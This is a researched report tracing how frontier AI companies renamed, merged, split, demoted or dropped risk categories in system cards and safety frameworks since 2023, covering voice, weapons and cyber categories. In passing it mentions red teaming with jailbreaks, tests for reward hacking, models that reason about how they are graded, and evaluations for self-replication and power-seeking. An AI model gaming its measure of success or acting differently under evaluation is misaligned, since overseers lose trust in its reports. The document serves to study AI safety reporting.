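# How risk categories were renamed, merged and dropped in frontier AI system cards since 2023

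## System cards, red teaming and the risk lists of 2023

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes with a new model to report which risks it tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. Today's form comes largely from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's main rivals released comparable documents the same year. Google published a technical report on its PaLM 2 model in May, Anthropic published its *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* in July, and Google published another technical report, *Gemini*, on the first Gemini models in December.

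All these documents sort their findings into risk categories, which are named classes of harm or dangerous capability, such as privacy or help with building weapons. Since 2023 the three companies have renamed some categories, merged or split others, moved a few into separate documents and stopped reporting on several. To tell whether a risk is growing, a reader first has to determine whether the old and new headings cover the same thing.

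### Cards and frameworks

The system card grew out of the model card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes the model card as a modest proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document giving a trained model's details, intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic described model cards in similar terms and promised one with every future release. OpenAI widened the scope with its GPT-4 system card, so named because it often covers the whole system around the model, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Labs use the terms loosely. Google DeepMind still issues "model cards", and for Gemini 3 Pro it divided the material among a short card, a longer safety report and a supplement on methods. The documents have also grown longer. Samadi counts 124 pages in Anthropic's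 card for the Claude 4 models, and treats such cards as public arguments for releasing a model as much as descriptions of it.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. In it, the company commits in advance to watch for certain dangers, sets the level of capability at which a model needs stronger protections, and states what it will do when a model reaches that level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

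All three frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each framework sets the thresholds, and the system card for each new model reports how the model compares with them.

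A recent card therefore carries two kinds of list. The first follows the company's content or usage policy and covers types of output the model should refuse to produce, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm. Testers send prompts designed to draw out each type and count how often the model complies. OpenAI was already doing this for GPT-4, with people and classifiers (programs that sort text) judging the answers. The second list follows the safety framework and covers abilities. Testers try to find the most the model can do and compare the result with a threshold.

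A low rate of harmful answers on the content list shows that the model refuses, at least when asked in the ways the testers tried, while a low score on the capability list suggests that it lacks the skill. A model could therefore refuse almost every harmful request in testing and still score alarmingly high on the capability list.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes both usage-policy tests and the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. It also includes material that fits neither list very well: tests for "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, and a first detailed assessment of whether the model's own behaviour is misaligned with what its makers want.

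In March 2023 the second kind of list hardly existed, because no company had yet published a framework. The GPT-4 card describes dangerous capabilities but sets no thresholds for them. Companies introduced thresholds over the following eighteen months. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) includes the catastrophic-risk assessments that the company had committed to in its policy, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes "Preparedness Evaluations" alongside its pages on societal impacts.

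The table lists the main cards and framework versions in order. Its only example from 2026 is the card for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose results Anthropic also summarises on its Transparency Hub.

| Date | Company | Card or framework |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 System Card |
| May 2023 | Google | PaLM 2 technical report |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 model card |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, first version |
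| December 2023 | Google | *Gemini* (Gemini 1.0 report) |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, first version |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 model card (addenda in June and October) |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, first version |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o System Card |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 2 |
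| April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 4 system card; Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 system card |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro model card and framework report |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 system card |

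### Red teaming and benchmarks

Red teaming means attacking something to find out how it fails. In military and security exercises, one group plays the enemy. With a language model, people or other programs try to make it produce something harmful before it is released to the public. OpenAI adopted a definition of red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", but conceded in its footnotes that it was using the term loosely, since its testers also did a lot of stress testing and edge-case probing.

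OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. It first guessed which areas carried the most risk, then gave the experts early versions of the model to probe. Their findings prompted further safety work and helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build. OpenAI then added safeguards and repeated the exercise. It also ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, 2023, a few days before release.

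Many of the card's findings concern GPT-4-early, OpenAI's name for a version with minimal safety measures, and show what the underlying model could do. OpenAI reports that the version released to the public behaved much better in most cases.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts. Testers run a model through all of them and report a score, and others can run the same set on later models, but it only catches the failures its makers had in mind. Red teaming can establish that a failure exists, sometimes one that nobody had thought to look for, but not how common it is. OpenAI acknowledged this in its card, describing its examples as cherry-picked and warning that one example cannot show the breadth of a problem.

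Red teaming and routine testing overlap in practice. When a red team finds a weakness, the company can turn it into a set of prompts and use them as a routine test. A later card may then report a test score under a heading that originated in red teaming. Here, "red-team-derived category" means any category under which a card reports red-team findings, regardless of who came up with the heading.

### The twelve headings of the GPT-4 card

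OpenAI introduced its list as "some of the specific risks" it had explored. The headings below are OpenAI's own. The last column gives the kind of evidence each section of the card relies on.

| Heading | What it covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Nonsensical or untruthful output, judged against a text that the user supplies or against facts about the world | Automatic tests and human raters |
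| Harmful content | Advice on self-harm, erotic or violent material, harassment and hate, help with planning attacks, directions to illegal content | Deliberate probing, plus tests with classifiers |
| Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service | Stereotypes, unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, worse performance for some groups and languages | Qualitative testing, almost all of it on representation |
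| Disinformation and influence operations | Text intended to mislead, including propaganda for a particular audience | Red teaming, plus studies of the earlier GPT-3 |
| Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons | Information useful to people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons | Red teaming, with search engines for comparison |
| Privacy | Identifying private individuals by combining scattered pieces of information | Examples of what the model can do |
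| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting software flaws; phishing and other ways of tricking people | Red teaming by outside security experts |
| Potential for risky emergent behaviors | Long-term planning, gathering power and resources, self-replication | Red teaming by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |
| Interactions with other systems | Uses of the model with tools attached; feedback loops; many institutions relying on one model | Red teaming for the tools, argument for the rest |
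| Economic impacts | Loss of jobs, lower wages, inequality, entrenched firms | Mostly existing research |
| Acceleration | Racing between developers, declining safety standards, faster AI development | Forecasts and a study of international effects |
| Overreliance | Users trusting the model too much, missing its mistakes and losing skills | Mostly argument, plus some early internal studies |

Five sections explicitly draw on the work of red teamers: disinformation, weapons, cybersecurity, emergent behaviors and interactions with other systems. The sections on harmful content and harms of representation probably draw on it too. There OpenAI mentions "intentional probing" and qualitative evidence from its evaluation process without explicitly crediting red teamers, but its recruits included specialists in fairness and in trust and safety, the policing of abuse on online platforms.

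The remaining five sections rely on other kinds of evidence. Of all twelve, only the hallucination section includes a score. OpenAI tested for "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which the model adds information missing from a text it should have stuck to, such as an article it is summarising, and "open-domain" hallucinations, in which it confidently makes a false claim about the world. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding the first kind and 19 points higher at avoiding the second. Both figures are differences from an older model on internal tests, so they give outsiders little to compare with a 2025 system card.

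OpenAI reported no test of the model for economic impacts. For acceleration, it studied the launch, asking forecasters with good track records how the timing and publicity of the release might affect racing between developers. Red teamers could not have found this by prompting the model. The list combines these risks with hate speech and phishing, which makes it a list of concerns, supported by whatever evidence was available for each.

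More than 50 experts took part in the red teaming. OpenAI names thirteen main fields: fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation and misinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. It chose the areas partly from risks already seen in language models and other AI systems, and partly from subjects in which users were showing more interest. The red teamers therefore started with existing categories, to which they added detail and sometimes made corrections.

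The thirteen fields do not match the twelve headings either. Chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk were all placed under weapons, in effect a merger made before the first system card was published. Law, education and healthcare have no heading. Privacy has a heading, although it is not one of the fields.

OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers was biased. It had picked people for prior research or experience in the chosen areas, which favoured those with higher education or industry backgrounds, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought it likely that its approach "privileges the kinds of risks that are top of mind" among academics and AI firms. A company that chooses its own testers and headings also has some freedom to leave out risks that would embarrass it. OpenAI seems not to have done this much here, since it included "acceleration",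 a heading under which it examined the harm its own launch might do.

In a footnote to the list, OpenAI says it does not intend the categories as an optimal or hierarchical taxonomy, and concedes that this disclaimer will not stop the list from favouring some perspectives. It adds that the categories are not mutually exclusive, because bias, misinformation and harmful content are often "deeply intertwined", and that drawing lines between them can narrow the problem.

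The risk categories in the GPT-4 system card overlap, and their headings do not always match their contents. One red teamer connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and used it to look for purchasable substitutes for a given compound. This work is clearly relevant to chemical weapons, but the card describes it under "Interactions with other systems" and only refers to it in the weapons section. The card covers phishing under cybersecurity, but phishing was also one of the tasks that the Alignment Research Center set when it tested for emergent behaviors. The heading of the weapons section includes conventional weapons, but a footnote narrows the section to unconventional ones.

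The twelve headings are a good baseline because they are early, detailed and wide-ranging. But OpenAI never presented them as a settled scheme, so if a later card arranges the same risks differently, OpenAI may not be breaking a promise. A heading can also disappear while the tests under it continue elsewhere. Even at the start, a test of chemistry tools could appear outside the weapons section.

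### Anthropic's tests for Claude 2

Anthropic organised its work around the qualities it wanted in an assistant, above all helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The Claude 2 card reports safety, alignment and capability evaluations that reflect this approach. The risks it covers are mainly harmful, biased or false answers, a much narrower range than OpenAI's.

Anthropic tested Claude 2 for harmful answers with a fixed set of prompts. Gizmodo reported that there were 328, including some common "jailbreaks" from the internet (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four, or about 1.2 percent. With so few failures, the true rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3 percent. The figure also combines all types of harm. The test has the form of a benchmark, with fixed prompts and a count as the result,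 but some of its content came from people who had been attacking chatbots.

Claude 2 did better on bias overall than its predecessor, Claude 1.3, according to the same article. TIME reported the week after the launch that the model still showed stereotype bias and made things up. Anthropic also warned of "confabulations".

Anthropic's Claude 2 card refers readers to two of the company's earlier papers for background on its methods, one on red teaming for human safety testing and one on evaluations written by language models for automated testing. The card itself reports scores, whereas OpenAI's card describes what particular experts tried and what happened.

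Anthropic described its national security work in a blog post about red teaming its models for "frontier threats", summarized in Plushcap's *July 2023 Summaries* (2023), a digest of company blogs. The company found that current models could produce sophisticated, accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level, and that output filters and changes to training could reduce the harmful part. OpenAI had included its equivalent work in its system card, under weapons.

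The honesty category deserves a closer look, because Anthropic soon split it. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, a two-page supplement to the Claude 2 card, divides honesty into three parts:

- Hallucinations, which here means treating something unreal as present. A model does this if someone asks it to summarise a document, attaches no document, and gets a summary anyway.
- Factual accuracy, or getting facts right from memory. Anthropic used 150 open-ended questions, many of them too hard for the model to be likely to know the answer, and scored a wrong answer differently from an admission of uncertainty. Naming the wrong city as the fifth most populous in Bolivia is worse than saying one is not sure.
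- Faithfulness to long documents. Claude 2.1 gave 30 percent fewer incorrect answers than before, and mistakenly concluded that a document supported a claim only a third to a quarter as often.

"Hallucinations" is a narrower category for Anthropic than for OpenAI. An invented fact about a Bolivian city is an open-domain hallucination in OpenAI's terms and a failure of factual accuracy in Anthropic's. Two cards from the same year could therefore report hallucination results for different kinds of error.

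The appendix has no section on harmful answers or bias because it updated only what had changed. Anthropic wrote an appendix instead of a full card because Claude 2.1 was not a new base model. The honesty heading is still in use, but its contents have changed. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery.

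### Google's lists for PaLM 2 and Gemini

For PaLM 2, the older of its two models, Google arranges risks differently again, by how people might use the model. It describes evaluating potential harms and bias in uses such as dialogue, classification and translation. The same risk can therefore appear under several uses. Toxic language, for example, matters both in a chatbot and in a program meant to detect it. Google also reports that it filtered out duplicate documents so that the model would memorise less of its training text, analysed how the data represents people, and built in control over toxic output. This account relies on measurement and data analysis and includes no red teaming.

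The Gemini 1.0 report of December 2023 is closer to the GPT-4 card, though it has several overlapping risk lists instead of one. Each list belongs to a stage of Google's process.

Google first carried out impact assessments to foresee a model's benefits and harms. They covered areas including factuality, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, "biorisk", and representation and inclusivity. Google used these assessments to develop policies for the model's behaviour on topics including child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment. For training, it drew up a more detailed list of about 20 types of harm, including medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour, and wrote or generated prompts for each.

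Separately from the policies, a group outside the development team tested for dangerous capabilities. Google gives biohazards, persuasion and cybersecurity as examples. The document therefore already has the two kinds of list found in later cards, one for policies and one for capabilities, months before Google DeepMind had a framework with thresholds. Hate speech and harassment fall under the policies. Biohazards and cybersecurity appear among both the capabilities and the areas of focus, while persuasion appears only among the capabilities.

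The evidence is uneven, but factuality was measured in tests that compared Gemini Pro before and after special training. The share of inaccurate answers fell from 7.9 to 3.4 percent. On questions that required the model to keep to its sources, its score rose from 40.2 to 59.7 percent. After the training it also hedged on about 69 percent of unanswerable questions, up from none.

In the December report, Google gave no results for the dangerous capabilities but promised more detail later. It used red teaming across the lists. Its internal specialists attacked the model in areas such as the policies and security, while outside groups tested it on topics including those in the White House Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. Google did not say what the red teams contributed to each heading, so the six areas of focus cannot be sorted into red-team-derived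 and benchmark categories as OpenAI's twelve can, except that factuality plainly rests on measured tests.

### Where the lists agreed and where they did not

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all began with falsehood, harmful output and bias, and each of these risks already had more than one name. Anthropic treated what OpenAI called hallucinations as part of honesty, and Google treated them as part of factuality. OpenAI's "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service" partly overlap with Google's "representation and inclusivity". All three companies also addressed biological and cyber dangers, if Anthropic's separate work on national security counts, but only OpenAI and Google gave them a heading in a 2023 card or report.

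This agreement is weaker evidence that the common core of the three lists is right than it would be if the lists were independent. Google, whose list came last, states that previous exercises in the industry informed its impact assessments, and cites OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own PaLM 2 report. All these documents also drew on much of the same academic literature on the risks of language models.

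The lists differed most clearly in the range of harms they covered. Only OpenAI had headings for economic effects, racing between developers, and users' growing dependence on the system, which are harms that no single answer from a model could cause. It also had a heading for the risk that a model might gather resources and copy itself, whereas Google's three examples of dangerous capabilities did not include autonomy. None of OpenAI's twelve headings mentions children, but Google made child safety a separate category, with evaluation targets set by an internal review council.

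The companies also used different categories for the risk that models could shape people's opinions. OpenAI defined its categories, disinformation and influence operations, by what a model might produce and why. Google defined its category, persuasion, as an ability, which a model might use while making only true statements. A model could become more persuasive without posing a greater disinformation risk, so the two headings were never quite interchangeable, even when both were new.

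## How to tell a renamed category from a merged or dropped one

A risk category has a name, a scope, a test and a consequence, and a company can change any one of these without changing the others. The name is the heading in the system card. The scope is the set of harms the category covers. The test may be a scored benchmark, a round of red teaming or just an argument. The consequence is what the company must do if the result is bad.

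The easiest part of a category to overlook is what the developer must do if a model scores badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o card of August 2024 gave results for both persuasion and speaker identification (working out who is talking in a recording). Persuasion belonged to the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI had committed to hold back any model that crossed the high-risk threshold until safeguards brought its score down to medium. Speaker identification had no threshold. If GPT-4o had done badly on it, OpenAI would presumably have trained the model further, but the framework did not require that.

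### Seven kinds of change

- Persistence: the category keeps its name and roughly its scope, and the company still tests for it and acts on the result. The result itself can change a great deal. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" on cybersecurity, while GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level in the same category, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
- Rename: only the name changes. In its card for the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) listed "Biological and Chemical Capability" among its framework categories. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers a family of voice models, the same category is "Biological and Chemical Risk".
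- Merge: several categories come under one heading and share one result. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), fabricated or compromising pictures of real people fall under "Other", together with religious satire and jailbreak attempts.
- Split: one category becomes several, each with its own result, as when Anthropic divided honesty into three parts for Claude 2.1.
- Demotion: the company still recognises the risk but drops its regular test or its threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk out of the group it measures at each covered release (now called Tracked Categories) and into the group it is still studying (Research Categories).
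- Relocation: the category moves to another document. Google DeepMind put its detailed framework results for Gemini 3 Pro in a separate report instead of the model card.
- Removal: the scope disappears from the company's current documents and has no successor. OpenAI's comparison of how well a voice model serves people with different accents seems to have gone this way, as explained below.

A single change often combines a new name with a change in substance. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI logged "Naming and substance updates" to its section on models that reason about how they will be graded. A reader who noticed only the new name would have mistaken this for a simple rename.

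### Comparing two cards

Someone with an old card and a new one can work through these steps for each category:

1. Describe the old scope without using its heading. "Speaker identification" becomes "the model tells a user whose voice is on a recording". Note the test and the consequence as well.
2. Check that the new model could cause this harm at all. A model that takes no audio cannot recognise a voice, so the right comparison is with the company's next voice model.
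3. Look for the scope in the new card under any heading, including the red-teaming section, the footnotes and any row called "Other". If it is there, compare the four parts to see what kind of change took place.
4. If it is missing, look in the safety framework and the reports published under it, then in the usage policy. A match is a relocation, but it may be a demotion too. A usage policy sets rules for customers and includes no test of the model.
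5. Call the category removed only when all these searches fail, and write down which documents they covered and the date of each.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used a similar procedure on safety frameworks, tracing each commitment in one version to its counterpart in the next and giving it one of six codes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. Zhu collected nine companion documents to tell relocation from removal. For instance, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, its commitments on security audits moved to a separate compliance document, while a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards was removed.

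Zhu's codes do not transfer directly to system cards, which Zhu excluded because they describe a single moment. The codes track obligations, so a pure rename counts as "retained", and merges and splits have no codes of their own. A card contains few obligations, and its names and tests matter more. If a company moves a commitment into its recommendations, Zhu would call it relocated. In the terms used above it is also a demotion, because it no longer binds anyone.

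Still, different coders seem able to distinguish removed items from relocated ones consistently. Zhu gave the codebook and a sample of fifty items to two other language models, and both agreed with the original outcome codes at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement, but no second human coded the sample.

Two of Zhu's rules are worth borrowing. First, when checking whether OpenAI had moved old commitments to another document, Zhu excluded a governance document because OpenAI published it thirteen months after the revision. Second, Zhu treats items listed after "including" as part of a commitment's scope, so dropping one is a real change, whereas items after "for example" only illustrate a rule. OpenAI described the voice risks in its GPT-4o card as "illustrative, and non-exhaustive", so it breaks no promise by leaving one out later. Its Tracked Categories are a definite list, so dropping one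 changes what the company has to measure.

### The voice risks of GPT-4o

GPT-4o could listen and speak, which brought risks that earlier text models did not have. More than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested it from March to June 2024. OpenAI then built several scored tests from what they found. Three of the resulting categories are missing from later cards for text models:

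- Unauthorised voice generation is the production of speech in a voice the model should not use, such as a copy of a real person's voice for a fraud. In rare cases GPT-4o did this by accident and answered in an imitation of the user. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices, made with actors, and added a classifier that cuts off any other.
- Speaker identification threatens privacy and could help with surveillance. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, except where the recording itself makes clear who is speaking or the user asks about a famous quotation.
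- Ungrounded inference is guessing something about a speaker that a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence or religion. OpenAI tested it together with "sensitive trait attribution", which covers traits a voice might plausibly reveal, such as an accent. It wanted the model to refuse questions about intelligence but to give a hedged answer about an accent.

The o3 and o4-mini card of April 2025 has no voice heading among its safety tests, but OpenAI had not dropped all three voice categories. These models work with text and images, and OpenAI used images to test ungrounded inference and the naming of people in photographs, which is the visual counterpart of speaker identification. On prompts written to trick it, o3 behaved correctly 92 percent of the time on ungrounded inference and 95 percent on identifying people.

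The image tests are older than the voice tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, lists person identification under privacy and ungrounded inference under harms of representation, allocation and quality of service. Both headings are among the twelve in the original GPT-4 card. So two of the three voice risks were existing categories that OpenAI had adapted to sound, and they remained in use for images when they went out of scope for voice.

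GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is a much fairer comparison. The table is a crosswalk, which maps each category in an old list to its place in a new one. It includes three other voice categories from the GPT-4o card.

| GPT-4o category, August 2024 | Result in 2024 | Treatment in the GPT-Live card, July 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised voice generation | Classifier caught 100% of meaningful departures from the approved voice | Red teaming for impersonation; no score | Demotion |
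| Speaker identification | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% during development | Red teaming under the same name; no score | Demotion |
| Ungrounded inference and sensitive trait attribution | Correct answers rose from 60% to 84% | Red teaming for identification of sensitive traits; no score | Demotion, perhaps with a narrower scope |
| Disparate performance on voice inputs | No significant gap between varied voices and OpenAI's own | No matching heading | Apparent removal |
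| Disallowed content | 93% of spoken answers safe, against 95% in text | Separate scores for each type of content, on new tests | Split |
| Erotic and violent speech | No score | Scores for "sexual" and "gore" | Split, with a test added |

The scores may be missing because OpenAI focused its testing elsewhere. It says the GPT-Live models already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation in early red teaming, so it concentrated on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. That is a sensible use of testers' time, but it leaves outsiders with no new score to compare with the 98 percent from 2024. The red teamers also tested models without the surrounding safeguards, whereas the 100 percent for GPT-4o measured one of those safeguards, so even a published score from the 2026 exercise would have measured something different.

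The protection seems to have outlasted the score. IT Brief UK reported that GPT-Live uses a fixed set of predefined voices, with safeguards against imitating real people. All three scopes also have counterparts in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20. OpenAI forbids customers to use someone's voice without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic, to carry out real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, or to classify people by inferring sensitive attributes. OpenAI's *Service terms* add a consent rule for a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

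Image and video models raise a risk similar to voice cloning, which is fake images of real people. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes limits, at the video model's launch, on uploading pictures that show a photorealistic person and on uploading any video. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI named convincing deepfakes as a new challenge but scored them only under "Other", so here too the risk stayed in scope without a separate score.

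The three voice risks were out of scope for text models, not dropped. By the 2026 voice release, OpenAI had demoted them from scored tests to red teaming.

The accent comparison, by contrast, counts as a removal by the steps above, at least from what OpenAI publishes. For GPT-4o, OpenAI compared 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries with three of its official voices on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The model did very slightly worse with the varied voices. The GPT-Live card contains no such comparison. The Tracked Categories do not cover the subject, and a usage policy hardly could, since it governs what customers do and unequal service is a fault in the product. The verdict is tentative because OpenAI introduced its list of red-teaming topics with "including", so the list may be incomplete, and the testers did work across languages. OpenAI has since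 added a card for GPT-Live-1.1 to its *Deployment safety* page, which is the better starting point for anyone repeating the exercise.

### When the heading misleads

One phrase can cover two different risks, as "sensitive trait attribution" and "acceleration" both have. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI used "sensitive trait attribution" for recognising gender, age and race in photographs, and tested whether the model did so equally well for different groups. Eleven months later, the GPT-4o card used the phrase for inferring traits such as accent or nationality from a voice, and classed guesses about race or gender identity as ungrounded inference. A reader who matched the two cards by heading would pair a test of equal accuracy across groups with a test of whether the model refuses or hedges when it should. Writing out each category's scope in plain words, as in step 1, catches this mistake.

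A category that keeps its name while its test changes is harder to spot. In its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI reported that 99.1 percent of outputs in the standard mode were safe on prompts designed to produce forbidden images (about 0.9 percent unsafe). In September, it reported 1.09 percent unsafe for the main Images 2.5 model and a new result of 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. The newer model therefore did better on the same test, although the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing its result with the April figure would instead suggest a decline in safety. A change in the prompts, the grading or the safeguards might explain why the two figures for Images 2.0 differ, but the cards do not show which.

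Results for the same category can also differ between tests within a single card. OpenAI scored the GPT-Live models on emotional reliance twice, once with recordings that users had agreed to share and once with synthetic speech written to probe the limits of its policy. GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the voice model it replaced on the users' recordings (0.82 against 0.88) and higher on the synthetic speech (0.91 against 0.72). The drop was not statistically significant, and OpenAI had chosen the recordings around cases that the old model handled badly. Even so, if OpenAI had published only one of the tests, a reader's view of whether the problem was improving would have depended on which one.

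### What a missing heading cannot show

Companies run tests that they do not write up in their system cards, so a missing heading does not prove that the testing stopped. In a footnote to the GPT-4o card, OpenAI mentions that it also evaluated the model's text and vision abilities and found no risks beyond those in its earlier cards. Many of the headings from those earlier cards do not appear in the GPT-4o card.

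A company may also rely on results for a different model. For GPT-4V, OpenAI carried over its findings on weapons and self-replication from GPT-4, reasoning that the ability to read images did not meaningfully change them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computation when it answers. An outsider can use the procedure to identify evidence that comes from another model, but not to judge whether the substitution is sound.

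Sometimes a company says that it skipped a test. OpenAI said it did not run its self-improvement evaluations on the GPT-Live models because those models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. Readers can assess that reasoning and disagree with it. When a heading is missing without an explanation, as with the accent comparison, the company may have run the test and found nothing, run it and not published the result, or not run it.

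## Weapons and cyberattacks: categories that persisted while their scope changed

Weapons and cyberattacks both had headings in OpenAI's first system card, and by mid-2025 all three companies were testing for them. OpenAI has since narrowed its weapons category from weapons in general to four kinds and then to two, and its capability tests for recent models cover only biology. It kept the name of its cybersecurity category but moved phishing elsewhere and changed the definition of the highest risk level.

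### How OpenAI's weapons category narrowed

For the GPT-4 card, red teamers put the same questions about weapons to the model and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 sped up the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy, and that its information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. But its answers were often too vague to use, long ones contained more mistakes, and the red teamers could not get it to engineer a new biochemical substance. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, because doing so also requires materials and equipment that are often hard to obtain.

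All of this concerned nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The conventional weapons in the heading appeared only in a footnote, with small arms as the example. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), had a category called CBRN that left out conventional weapons. The 2025 version does not cover them either, probably because help with a weapon such as a rifle would fall far short of the harm the framework is meant to address, which OpenAI now defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

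The closest thing to a successor for the conventional weapons category is in OpenAI's list of harmful content. That list already included help with planning attacks in 2023, and OpenAI tested how GPT-6 Astra handles conversations that hint at violence and requests for help with a violent attack. These tests measure whether the model responds safely, not how much it knows about weapons. Conventional weapons therefore count as a removed category, though the removal is small because OpenAI had never reported a test of them.

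| OpenAI document | Heading | Weapons with a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 System Card, March 2023 | Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons | None, as the card sets no thresholds |
| Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | CBRN | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and Chemical | Biological and chemical |
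| Frontier Governance Framework, undated | CBRN | Biological and chemical |

The risk levels changed along with the heading. In the 2023 framework, a model was High risk if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), limits this level to models that could help novices with basic training create known biological or chemical threats. The help must also go well beyond what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Without a fixed date, each model could be judged only slightly more helpful than the last.

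OpenAI no longer rates a model Critical, the highest level, for helping anyone at all to create a known threat. A model that can complete the whole production cycle without human help still reaches Critical, but only if the threat is biological. In 2023, any CBRN threat would have counted.

OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats but uses biological tests as the indicator for the whole category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but a much weaker reason to treat a biology score as a measure of chemical ability, since a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

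OpenAI based GPT-6 Astra's High rating in the combined biological and chemical category on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, all in biology. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored about 56 percent, while 36 virologists had averaged 22 percent. It passed OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests, one of them only because OpenAI, to be cautious, counts refusals as correct answers. It stayed below the warning level on all four current tests for Critical, which are also biological. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) keeps the main heading "Biological and Chemical Capabilities", but its subheadings for the High and Critical tests mention only biological capabilities.

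### The demotion of nuclear and radiological risks

OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risks a Research Category in its 2025 framework, saying that a company cannot fully study them outside a classified setting because the law controls both the information and the equipment involved. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, it wrote, but building a working weapon takes considerable classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment.

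OpenAI had already made the physical part of this argument in 2023, when it said biological and chemical weapons were the greater worry if novices gained access, because their material requirements were "not as onerous".

The claim about testing is harder to assess, because OpenAI had recently done some. For o1, a reasoning model from 2024, OpenAI brought in nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics, screened for experience in government and industry. It trained them on the framework's risk levels and had them question an unreleased version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. Outsiders could therefore probe at least part of the risk. Such an exercise may not settle whether the answers would help someone build a weapon, and OpenAI's word "fully" allows for that distinction.

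Since the demotion, no nuclear test result obliges OpenAI to take a set action. If a model reaches High for biological and chemical threats, OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards in place before release. For nuclear and radiological threats, the framework lists only a "potential response", which is to heighten safeguards and consider further steps in consultation with the US government. OpenAI no longer includes nuclear risk among the capabilities it measures, but it still builds its models to refuse high-risk questions about making weapons, and tests whether they do.

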